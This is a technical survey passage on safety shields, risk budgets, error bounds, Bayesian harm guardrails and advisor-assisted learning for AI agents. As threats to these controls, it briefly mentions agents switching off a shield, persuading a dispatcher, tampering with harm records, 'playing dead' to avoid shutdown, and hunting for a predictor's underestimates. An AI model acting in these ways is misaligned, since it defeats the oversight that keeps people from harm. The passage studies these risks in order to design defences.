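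Constrained planners and aspiration-based designs can both meet a condition on an expected value by mixing extreme actions. An agent told to restore the average global temperature could choose randomly between causing an ice age and runaway warming, with probabilities that give the right expected temperature. Aspiration-based designs reduce this danger by preferring intermediate actions, but a constrained planner has no such preference and can therefore choose a policy like occasionally dumping the load.

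### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

A designer who can't retrain the agent needs a shield that works with any policy. When the acceptable risk is zero, strict exclusion makes every policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states in which no shield can do both.

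The proof is easiest to follow for a limit of 50%. Suppose a vehicle is randomly sent to a north or a south depot with equal probability. At either depot, the agent can drive carefully, which never causes a spill, or recklessly, which always does. The five states are the start, the two depots, delivery and the spill.

| Reckless at | Probability of a spill | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither depot | 0% | Yes |
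| North only | 50% | Yes |
| South only | 50% | Yes |
| Both depots | 100% | No |

Suppose the vehicle is at the north depot and the agent proposes to drive recklessly. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with an agent that is reckless only in the north, whose policy is safe. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow reckless driving in the north and, for the same reason, in the south. But then it never blocks an agent that is reckless at both depots, and that agent always causes a spill.

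The shield cannot calculate the total risk of the agent's policy because it observes only one run. At the north depot, it has the same information whether the agent would have been careful or reckless in the south. Someone who could read the entire policy could calculate its total risk.

The example also works for other limits if the probabilities are changed. With a limit of 10%, the start can lead directly to a spill 5% of the time, directly to delivery 85% of the time, and to each depot 5% of the time. An agent that is reckless at one depot then has a total risk of exactly 10%, and one that is reckless at both has a total risk of 15%. In general, for a limit ν, the start can lead to each depot with probability x, directly to a spill with probability ν − x, and directly to delivery with probability 1 − ν − x, where x is the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2.

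The theorem is about the probability of reaching bad states, but it also applies to expected harm. If a spill has a harm of 2τ and a delivery has none, keeping expected harm to at most τ means keeping the probability of a spill to at most 50%. The same proof then works, so the impossibility holds for every positive harm limit τ.

Any limit on expected harm can also be converted into a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state, if every plan finishes. Let H be the largest harm h(e) of any end state e, and add to each end state an imaginary lottery that leads to a bad state with probability h(e)/H. A plan's expected harm is then H times its probability of reaching the bad state, so a harm limit of τ becomes a probability limit of τ/H. In the delivery example, H is 50, so the limit becomes 2%, and the fast shortcut exceeds it at 2.392%. A designer can then use the shields below, or the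 budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, to limit expected harm.

Those budgets don't contradict the theorem, because the agent supplies the missing information when it has to divide a budget of 50% between the two depots at the start. An agent that intends to be reckless only in the north gives the north depot a budget of 100% and the south depot none. The shield can then enforce that division wherever the vehicle goes.

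### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without such a declaration, a shield has to assume what the agent would have done in the branches it didn't visit. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case and one for the worst.

The **optimistic shield** assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere off the observed path. It keeps a running total of the extra expected harm from decisions on that path. Each decision adds q(s, a) − m(s), multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows a proposed action if the total, including that action, is at most τ − m(s₀). Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

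This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices on the observed path are consistent with some safe policy. In the depot example, reckless driving in the north adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is just within the limit. The same is true in the south, so the shield allows the agent that always causes a spill. More branches make the problem worse. With a hundred equally likely depots and a limit of 1%, the shield would allow reckless driving at every one.

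The **pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the largest expected harm that any policy could cause and tracks how much the agent's observed choices have reduced it. It allows anything other than the safest actions only if this reduction brings the worst case within the limit. The shield makes every policy safe and interferes only if the choices observed so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. In the depot example, it blocks reckless driving at both depots, so it is no more permissive than strict exclusion.

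The two shields also differ in the earlier example, where the agent faces three successive 10% risks and can avoid the first two. The limit is 20%, and the total risk ranges from 10% if the agent avoids both to 27.1% if it avoids neither.

- The optimistic shield can allow up to 0.1 of extra risk. Taking the first risk adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. Taking the second would add another 0.081, so the shield blocks it.
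- The pessimistic shield requires a reduction of 0.071 from the worst case. Taking the first risk gives no reduction, so the shield blocks it, although an agent that took only this one would be safe. Avoiding the first risk gives a reduction of 0.081, and the shield then allows the second.

The optimistic shield handles this example correctly because every failure ends the run. The agent therefore makes all its decisions on a single path, and the shield accounts for all of them. The shield becomes unsafe when chance or the agent's own randomising creates several paths on which the agent can take risks.

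### Saturated shields

**Saturated** shields lie between these two. A saturated shield allows only safe policies, and extending it to allow any other policy would make it unsafe. In the depot example, one saturated shield allows reckless driving only in the north and another allows it only in the south. Others divide the risk by letting the agent drive recklessly with probability up to p in the north and up to 1 − p in the south, for any p between 0 and 1.

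Each saturated shield fixes how the budget is divided among the branches, so the designer makes that choice instead of the agent. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield always exists and that all of them allow at least as much as the pessimistic shield. Their proof gives no reason to prefer one saturated shield to another, so someone still has to decide whether the people near the north depot or the south depot should bear the risk.

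There is no general algorithm for computing a complete saturated shield, but one can be approximated from records of an agent's behaviour. The approximation algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. For each recorded choice in turn, it computes how much risk the most dangerous policy could cause if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the limit, the algorithm adds the choice permanently. The resulting shield is always safe and becomes more permissive with more data. It also depends on the order of the records, because adding a risky but useless choice early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful choice later.

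The algorithm can also run while the agent is operating. After each of the agent's runs, or episodes, it considers the choices the agent proposed and updates the shield for the next episode. The agent therefore can't make a newly approved choice until the next episode.

Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step can be unsafe, even if every shield used along the way is safe. The updates are meant to let the agent make a safe choice as soon as it proposes it. Suppose the first shield allows no reckless driving. If the vehicle goes north and the agent proposes to drive recklessly, the algorithm calculates that allowing this gives a worst-case spill probability of 50%, and it updates the shield at once. If the vehicle goes south instead, the algorithm makes the same calculation for the south, because the shield still forbids reckless driving in the north. The agent therefore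 drives recklessly in both cases and always causes a spill. To prevent this, the algorithm has to fix the shield's rules before chance decides where the vehicle goes.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and the battery-powered device described earlier. In each, they used one agent that sought reward and ignored safety, one that was more timid and one that acted at random. The table shows results for the reward-seeking agent on the two drone tasks. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's proposed choices that the shield left unchanged.

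| Shield | Small task, limit 5%: failures | Allowed | Large task, limit 20%: failures | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Strict exclusion | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Difference-based | 0.1% | 21.1% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built from records | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
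| Updated after each episode | 4.9% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The shields built from records used almost the whole risk limit in both tasks. In the large task, this let them allow more than four times as many choices as strict exclusion. In the small task, which had a tighter limit, they gained only about five percentage points. Updating after each episode worked nearly as well as having a million steps of records in advance.

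The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as strict exclusion throughout the experiments. The optimistic shield was often little better than no shield. In the corridor, the random agent failed 73% of the time with or without the optimistic shield, even when the limit was 5%.

The difference-based shield did best on the large drone task, where it stayed within the limit and allowed 91.5% of choices. But nothing guarantees such a result, and the same kind of shield made no difference with the battery-powered device.

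They also built shields that ignore the history and allow the same choices every time the agent visits a given state. These need less data, because once the algorithm allows a choice in a state, that choice stays available on every later visit. On the large drone task, such a shield allowed no more choices than strict exclusion did. On the battery task with a limit of 20%, it allowed 92.4% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, slightly more than the 90.8% that the history-based shield allowed.

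Even the slowest shield was fast enough, handling about 700 decisions per second on the small drone task, including simulation time. No shield needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. The shields built from records usually came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. All these calculations used the exact transition probabilities of the simulated environments.

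## What the guarantee is worth when the model or the harm estimate is wrong

Strict exclusion keeps expected harm at or below τ in the model. This guarantee holds in the real world only if the transition model and the harm estimates h(e) are correct, the model includes every harmful outcome, and the agent has no options that the model leaves out.

### The four premises

Strict exclusion depends only on which transition probabilities are zero, so the dangerous mistake in the transition model is to treat a possible outcome as impossible. If the true spill rate is 2%, there is a 55% chance of making thirty fast deliveries without a spill. A modeller who has seen only those thirty might leave the spill out. Strict exclusion would then permit driving fast, and the planner would choose it because it earns the most. The expected harm would be 0.2 under the model but 1.196 in reality. Methods that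 use the least harm-to-go or a harm budget rely on the probabilities themselves, so smaller mistakes also affect them.

Errors in h matter only for end states that pass the test. When τ is 1, the planner never risks a spill, whether its expected harm is 40 or 60. But if h gives late delivery an expected harm of 0.1 when the true value is 3 because some loads contain medicine, the planner still takes the main road every time and causes an expected harm of 3.

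If nobody has thought of a harmful outcome, neither the transitions nor the harm estimates include it. Checking the model against past records won't reveal the gap until the outcome occurs.

The last premise is that the agent can affect the world only through the actions the shield checks. It may have other ways, such as switching off the shield or persuading a dispatcher to send a second vehicle down the shortcut. The modeller can add these actions to the shield's list, but only those somebody has thought of. The agent may also be wrong about which state it is in, and handling that requires a different kind of model.

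### An error bound

If the errors are small, expected harm can exceed τ only by a limited amount. Suppose that each estimate of h is wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that for every state and action, the modelled and true probabilities differ by at most δ in **total variation**, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. Every plan finishes within T steps, and harm never exceeds H. Then

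true expected harm ≤ τ + ε + TδH.

To prove this, we run the model and the real process side by side and match their random draws so that, whenever they are in the same state, both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that they separate within T steps is then at most Tδ, and if they do, the real process causes harm of at most H. Otherwise both finish in the same end state, where the true harm exceeds the estimate by at most ε. The average harm estimate in the model is at most τ, so adding the three terms TδH, ε and τ gives the bound.

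With T = 20, δ = 0.001 and H = 50, the model term TδH adds 1, so a planner with τ = 1 and perfect harm estimates can guarantee only that true expected harm is at most 2. The true expected harm can come close to this bound. Suppose each of the 20 steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a spill with harm 50 that the model leaves out, and the plan otherwise ends with an expected harm of exactly 1. A spill then happens with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%, and the expected harm is 0.0198 × 50 + 0.9802 × 1 = 1.97. Under strict exclusion, the model term disappears if the model lists every possible outcome, however wrong its probabilities are.

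The larger the worst harm, the more accurate the model must be. To be 95% confident that an outcome has a probability below 0.001, someone must try the action about 3,000 times without the outcome occurring. If H is a million instead of 50, keeping the model term at 1 requires a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 60 million trials of each action in each state to establish. Nobody can collect that much data about a disaster, so confidence has to come from understanding how the disaster could happen.

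A designer can compensate for errors by lowering the test threshold from τ to τ − ε − TδH. In the example with τ = 1, the lower threshold is at most zero, and none of the delivery end states would pass.

The margin for error in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's welfare filter makes a similar correction. It includes the term

2 · ΔU · d′ / (1 − γ)².

Here ΔU is the range of welfare in one period, γ is the discount factor, and d′ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the model and the truth. Apart from the factor of 2, this term is TδH in different notation. The effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), and the range of total welfare is ΔU/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, ΔU = 2.5 and d′ = 0.001, the effective number of steps is 20, the range is 50, and the term is 2.

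The rest of the margin covers errors from simulating a limited number of futures, asking a limited number of people about their welfare, and looking a limited number of steps ahead. With the figures above, the planner must look 122 steps ahead to bring the look-ahead error below 0.1, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem holds for a model of any accuracy, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer warn that as the model gets worse, fewer actions pass, and eventually none do. They also note that measuring the model's accuracy exactly would require knowing the true model, so in practice one must use a conservative estimate.

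The error bound grows with the number of steps, so a tiny error can matter a great deal in a plan with no time limit. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study a related problem for agents that are supposed to shut down in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. Suppose that in one MDP, every policy whose reward is within a certain distance of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within half that distance shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead".

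A policy plays dead by going to a state that closely resembles being shut down but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. A delivery model has a similar problem if it treats "parked" as an end state but the vehicle might roll away. If the chance of rolling away is 0.1% at each step, it is 2% within 20 steps and 99% within 5,000.

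### How planning seeks out errors

The error bound holds only if no estimate is wrong by more than ε. A designer usually knows only the typical size of the errors, and a planner tends to select the end states where the errors are largest.

Suppose 1,000 end states each have a true harm of 2, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With τ = 1, an end state passes only if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low. About 23 of the 1,000 (2.3%) pass, with an average estimated harm of about 0.81.

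The test correctly rejects 97.7% of these unsafe end states, but a planner picks end states for their reward, not at random. If the 23 that pass have higher reward than the safe ones, a planner that can reach them will choose among them, and its plan will end in an unsafe state every time. A wider search makes this more likely, because the chance that at least one passes rises from 21% with ten unsafe candidates to 90% with a hundred.

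Lowering the threshold would block more unsafe end states, but it would also block many ordinary deliveries. To have only a 5% chance of passing any of the 1,000 unsafe end states, the planner would need a threshold of about 0.06. An ordinary delivery with a true harm of 0.2 and the same estimation error would then pass only 39% of the time. Better estimates help much more. If the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.25, the original threshold is four standard deviations below the true harm of the unsafe end states, and the expected number that pass drops from 23 to 0.03.

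A designer can also make a second estimate of every end state that passes. If its errors are independent of those in the first estimate, only about one in 44 of the unsafe states passes again. Two estimates from the same data or neural network may share errors, and then the second adds little.

Another remedy is to combine each estimate with knowledge about end states in general. Suppose the true harms of similar end states average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate of 0.81 with a typical error of 0.5 then implies an expected harm of about 1.4, so the end state fails. This correction still works after the planner has picked the lowest estimates, but it requires the right assumptions about end states in general.

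### Planning against a range of probabilities

To allow for errors in the transition model, a planner can use ranges instead of single probabilities. An **interval MDP** gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. A **robust MDP** allows any set of probability distributions for each state and action. In both, the planner computes the least harm-to-go from the worst probabilities allowed:

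m(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

When each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval, the worst case is easy to find. The planner gives every next state its lowest probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most harmful next states first, up to each one's upper limit.

In the delivery example, the slow shortcut has an expected harm of at most 1 as long as its spill probability is at most 1.6%. If a company has recorded 10 spills in 1,000 slow trips, a 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the expected harm is 1.10, so the planner rejects the shortcut. With 100 spills in 10,000 trips, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The expected harm is then at most 0.80, so the planner accepts the shortcut, although the best estimate is 1% in both cases.

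If a model has 1,000 separate 95% confidence intervals, about 50 will miss the true value, and a reward-seeking planner will tend to choose high-reward actions that those errors make look safe. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 intervals are right, the designer needs a confidence level of about 99.995% for each one. This makes the intervals wider and the planner more cautious.

If every outcome's probability range is a single number, the calculation gives the ordinary least harm-to-go. Strict exclusion is the opposite extreme, in which every listed outcome may have any probability from 0 to 1. Whatever the ranges, the calculation does not protect against an outcome that the modeller has wrongly declared impossible.

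The calculation can also be too cautious, because it uses the worst-case probabilities in every state at once. Suppose a load is unbalanced, so that a bend in one direction has a 1.5% chance of causing a spill and a bend in the other has a 0.5% chance, but nobody knows which direction is worse. A route with one left bend and one right bend has a total risk of about 2% either way. Backward induction takes the worst case at each bend separately and gives about 3%.

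### The most cautious plausible theory

A planner can avoid such impossible combinations by comparing complete theories of how the world works. In the example, left bends are dangerous under one theory and right bends under another. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to limit the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is right.

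They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. Following the most pessimistic member avoids this, but that member's theory may be very implausible. So they look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The system gives each theory a **prior** probability before seeing any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update this to a **posterior** probability as data arrive.

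The first result applies to data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It assumes a finite or countably infinite list of theories, each a different distribution, that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. Once the true theory is the most probable, another theory can have a higher product of posterior and predicted harm probability only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. So after enough data, the theory with the highest product predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. The result gives no bound on how much data is enough.

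An agent's data are rarely independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below η times its prior, where η is an error rate that the designer chooses. The proof relies on the fact that 1 divided by this posterior never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/η times its starting value is at most η.

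With probability at least 1 − η, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm probability, divided by η times the prior of the true theory. This bound is often useless. With η = 5% and a prior of one in a thousand for the true theory, the bound is 20,000 times the highest product, which is usually above 1.

A stronger result uses a shortlist of theories. The planner ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is less than η times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − η, the true theory is always on the shortlist. The highest harm probability on the shortlist is then never below the true harm probability.

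The following example has four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of combined posterior | Predicted harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the shortlist contains only A and B, and the estimated harm probability is 1%. With α = 0.05, it also includes C, and the estimate is 20%. With α = 0.01, it includes all four, and the estimate is 90%. The posterior-weighted average harm probability over all the theories is 3.8%.

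Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on these results in a simulation where an agent chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines the rewards, and an action's average reward is the number of positions where both the action and the list have a 1. The agent learns about which of the 1,024 possible lists is the right one from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the agent "dies" and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

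One guardrail used the true harm probabilities, which would not be available in practice. There were almost no deaths when the limit on each action's probability of harm was low enough, but many when the limit was 10%. If every action had a 10% chance of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005 for an error rate of 5%, and it provides no guarantee once α is above about 0.001.

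The experiment also shows that an average can mislead. For large α, the shortlist overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, it usually underestimated harm.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that interferes with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit any amount of data equally well. If α is small enough, both are very likely to stay on the shortlist until the records first fail. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

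One open question is how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the harm probabilities, and in particular how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find ones whose harm the network underestimates. This is the selection problem again, except that the agent may get better at finding the network's mistakes as it learns.

### Does the guarantee presuppose safety?

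*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short critique submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that the bound is circular. The bound holds only if the true theory is among those considered. Checking this for a system that works in many areas would mean checking that its picture of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The critique adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing.

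Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory, even if the true theory is missing. But the closest theory may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the true chance of a spill is 1%, and the only two theories put it at 0.01% and 10%. By relative entropy, the standard measure of closeness, 0.01% is closer. The posterior therefore settles on a theory that underestimates the risk by a factor of 100, and so does the search for the most cautious plausible theory. Counting the spills would reveal the mistake, however, so a designer can sometimes discover that the true theory is missing.

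The charge of circularity is too strong. A designer only has to know that the true theory is among those considered, not which one it is, and the theorem then covers every action an agent might propose. Engineers reason similarly when they test the strength of steel once and use the result to check many different bridges. The charge is more convincing for a system that may face almost any situation, because nobody can list the relevant theories with much confidence.

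*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer to the critique, though it doesn't discuss it. The paper presents a safety case for Scientist AI, a planned system that would predict the probability of harm and withhold any answer that raised it too much. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes the argument in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

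The safety case explicitly requires that the theories considered include a correct one. To make this plausible, it allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which can express every known scientific model. Shorter theories have a higher prior probability.

Such a broad set is more likely to contain the truth, but it gives the truth a tiny prior. If the shortest correct theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and the prior halves with every bit, that theory's prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. For an error rate of 5%, the shortlist method would need an α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would then have to account for very far-fetched theories until the data had ruled them out overwhelmingly.

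The main theorem in the safety case is also narrower in scope than the 2024 bound, because it measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the true state of the world. Bengio and colleagues say that whether this posterior recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". The theorem proves that the chance of training producing a predictor that lets through too much harm by this measure is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same prediction error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

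They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail makes 100 wrong judgements about each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors with a common cause, such as a gap in the training data, could make the share far larger.

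C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing in training favours the dangerous cases. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case doesn't cover harm from isolated honest mistakes or from inputs designed to fool the predictor. It therefore wouldn't cover a predictor that simply underestimates the chance of a spill, or an agent that searches for such underestimates. It also assumes that a guardrail with the ideal posterior would keep the total risk of a series of answers acceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger one, and suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers.

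### Learning with an advisor's help

If nobody has a good model, the agent has to learn one, and some mistakes can't be undone. Kosoy (2019) gives an example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a "trap", where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so no learning method does well in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

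Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Choosing randomly among safe actions can be enough, so the advisor may perform much worse than the agent eventually will.

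The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. Any action that passes this test is safe, provided the true hypothesis is on the list. The agent also removes any hypothesis whose probability becomes very small, which carries a slight risk of removing the true one.

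Kosoy proves bounds on the agent's loss and on how often it delegates to the advisor. With discount factor γ, the agent's average loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans for a period 16 times as long, the bound on its average loss halves and the number of delegations about doubles. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and it again requires the true hypothesis to be one the agent considers.

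These conditions are too strict if a catastrophe is already approaching. Every delay then makes it more likely, so an advisor who never reduces long-term value would already have to know the best way to prevent it. A modified method divides states into dangerous ones, where the catastrophe may still happen, and safe ones, where someone has prevented it. The advisor must meet the original conditions in safe states, but may lose a little long-term value at each step in dangerous ones.

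Let r be the chance of catastrophe at each dangerous step, and t the expected number of steps the best policy needs to reach safety. If r is much larger than 1 − γ, and t is much smaller than 1/(1 − γ), the agent's loss is at most proportional to

r · t^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4).

In one example, the agent must enter a secret code of n binary digits to prevent a catastrophe that has a 1/n⁵ chance of occurring at each step. Entering a wrong code causes the catastrophe immediately. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random and will almost never confirm a wrong code, but has some chance of confirming the right one. With 40 digits there are about a trillion codes, and the catastrophe happens after about 100 million steps on average, so the advisor working alone will almost certainly fail. Someone who knew the code could enter it with about a one in 2.5 million risk of catastrophe.

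The agent has a fixed list of candidate codes. It can enter one and then delegate to see whether the advisor confirms it. As the code length n grows, with 1 − γ shrinking as 1/n⁶, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches zero while the advisor's approaches one. An advisor can therefore help prevent a catastrophe that they could not prevent alone, as long as they can recognise a solution and the agent can propose a short list that contains it. But the upper bound on the agent's risk shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so the code must be 16 times as long to halve the bound.

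Asking for help is not enough to avoid catastrophe without further assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances in each round. They prove that, in general, any learning method either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn the policy when mistakes are fatal, and its rate of questions falls towards zero.

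The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek reward, in environments with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues argue that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask about every state. They assume that what the agent learns in one state also applies in similar states, but less reliably the more the states differ. The agent asks for help when a state is unlike any it has seen. Their agent aims to do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can do better than its advisor.

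The loss from learning in this way depends on how many dimensions a state has. If states have n dimensions, the upper bound on the average loss per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

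## Planning when the agent cannot see which state it is in

Strict exclusion, the least harm-to-go and harm budgets all assume the agent knows its current state. But a delivery agent may not know whether its container has a hairline crack, or which of two junctions it has reached in fog.

### Beliefs

In a **partially observable MDP** (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state. After each action a, it receives an observation o with probability P(o | s′, a), where s′ is the state the action led to. The agent keeps a **belief** b, a probability distribution in which b(s) is the probability that it is in state s.

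When the agent takes action a and receives observation o, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum is over all states s the agent might have been in. P(o | b, a) is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 1% of containers have a hidden crack, and a pressure gauge reads normal for 95% of sound containers and 10% of cracked ones. After a normal reading, the probability of a crack falls from 1% to 0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.11%.

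The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict what happens next. Given a belief and an action, the model determines the probability of each observation, and each observation leads to exactly one new belief. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its belief, so in this larger MDP it always knows its state. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to extend backward equations to hidden states. The difficulty is that even two hidden states give infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1.

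The expected harm of finishing with belief b is the average of h over the possible end states:

h(b) = Σ b(e) · h(e).

Suppose a cracked container would leak after delivery and do harm 60, while a sound one would do none. If the agent delivers the container without checking it, the expected harm at the end is h(b) = 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.6. This passes with τ = 1, although one of the two possible end states is plainly unsafe. The leak already has its own end state, but that doesn't stop the plan from passing if the planner tests only the average.

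### Three rules for hidden danger

A designer can apply the harm threshold to a POMDP in three ways:

- The **support rule** excludes a final belief if any end state in its support is unsafe. The support is the set of states that the belief gives a probability above zero.
- The **belief rule** excludes a final belief b if h(b) > τ.
- The **start rule** limits only the expected harm of the whole plan, calculated from the starting belief.

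A plan that satisfies the support rule also satisfies the belief rule, because an average of numbers that are all at most τ is at most τ. A plan that satisfies the belief rule also satisfies the start rule, because the plan's expected harm is the average of h(b) over the beliefs it might finish with. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the table shows for τ = 1 and an agent that sees a spill but not a crack.

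| Plan | Support rule | Belief rule | Start rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the unchecked container | Excluded | Allowed (0.6) | Allowed (0.6) |
| Slow shortcut | Excluded | Excluded (50 after a spill) | Allowed (0.698) |
| Fast shortcut | Excluded | Excluded (50 after a spill) | Excluded (1.196) |

If the agent can see everything, every support contains a single state, and the support and belief rules both become strict exclusion.

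To apply the support rule to earlier decisions, the planner runs strict exclusion on sets of states. It forbids an action if any possible observation could leave the agent with an excluded set. Under the belief rule, it does the same with beliefs instead of sets of states. The start rule excludes no beliefs, so the planner solves a constrained MDP over beliefs, in which low expected harm after one observation can offset high expected harm after another.

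The support rule does not depend on how unlikely the danger is. Three normal gauge readings with independent errors reduce the probability of a crack to about 1 in 85,000, but the support still includes the state in which the container is cracked. Only a test that never misses a crack can remove that state. The belief rule does use the probability, so it would forbid the delivery after a low reading, when the probability of a crack is 15%.

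A planner can't simplify the problem by testing each possible state separately. Suppose the agent is at one of two junctions in fog. At the north junction, turning left leads into a flood that would do harm 50, and at the south junction, turning right does. An agent that knew where it was could always avoid the flood, so the least harm-to-go is 0 at both junctions. If the agent is at the north junction with probability p, turning left has an expected harm of 50p and turning right 50(1 − p), so

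m(b) = min{50p, 50(1 − p)}.

This is 25 when the junctions are equally likely. In general, m(b) is at least the average of m(s) over the possible states, because an agent that doesn't know its state can't choose a different action for each one. A planner that passes back m(b) and allows actions with an expected harm of at most 1 would let the agent turn only if it was at least 98% sure of its location, whereas the support rule would forbid turning unless it was certain.

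### Safe regions made of belief supports

The support rule makes computation much easier, because a POMDP with finitely many states has finitely many supports. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this to find safe regions for agents that must reach a goal with probability one and never enter a bad state. They call a belief winning if some policy achieves both, and prove that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing. The planner therefore needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are.

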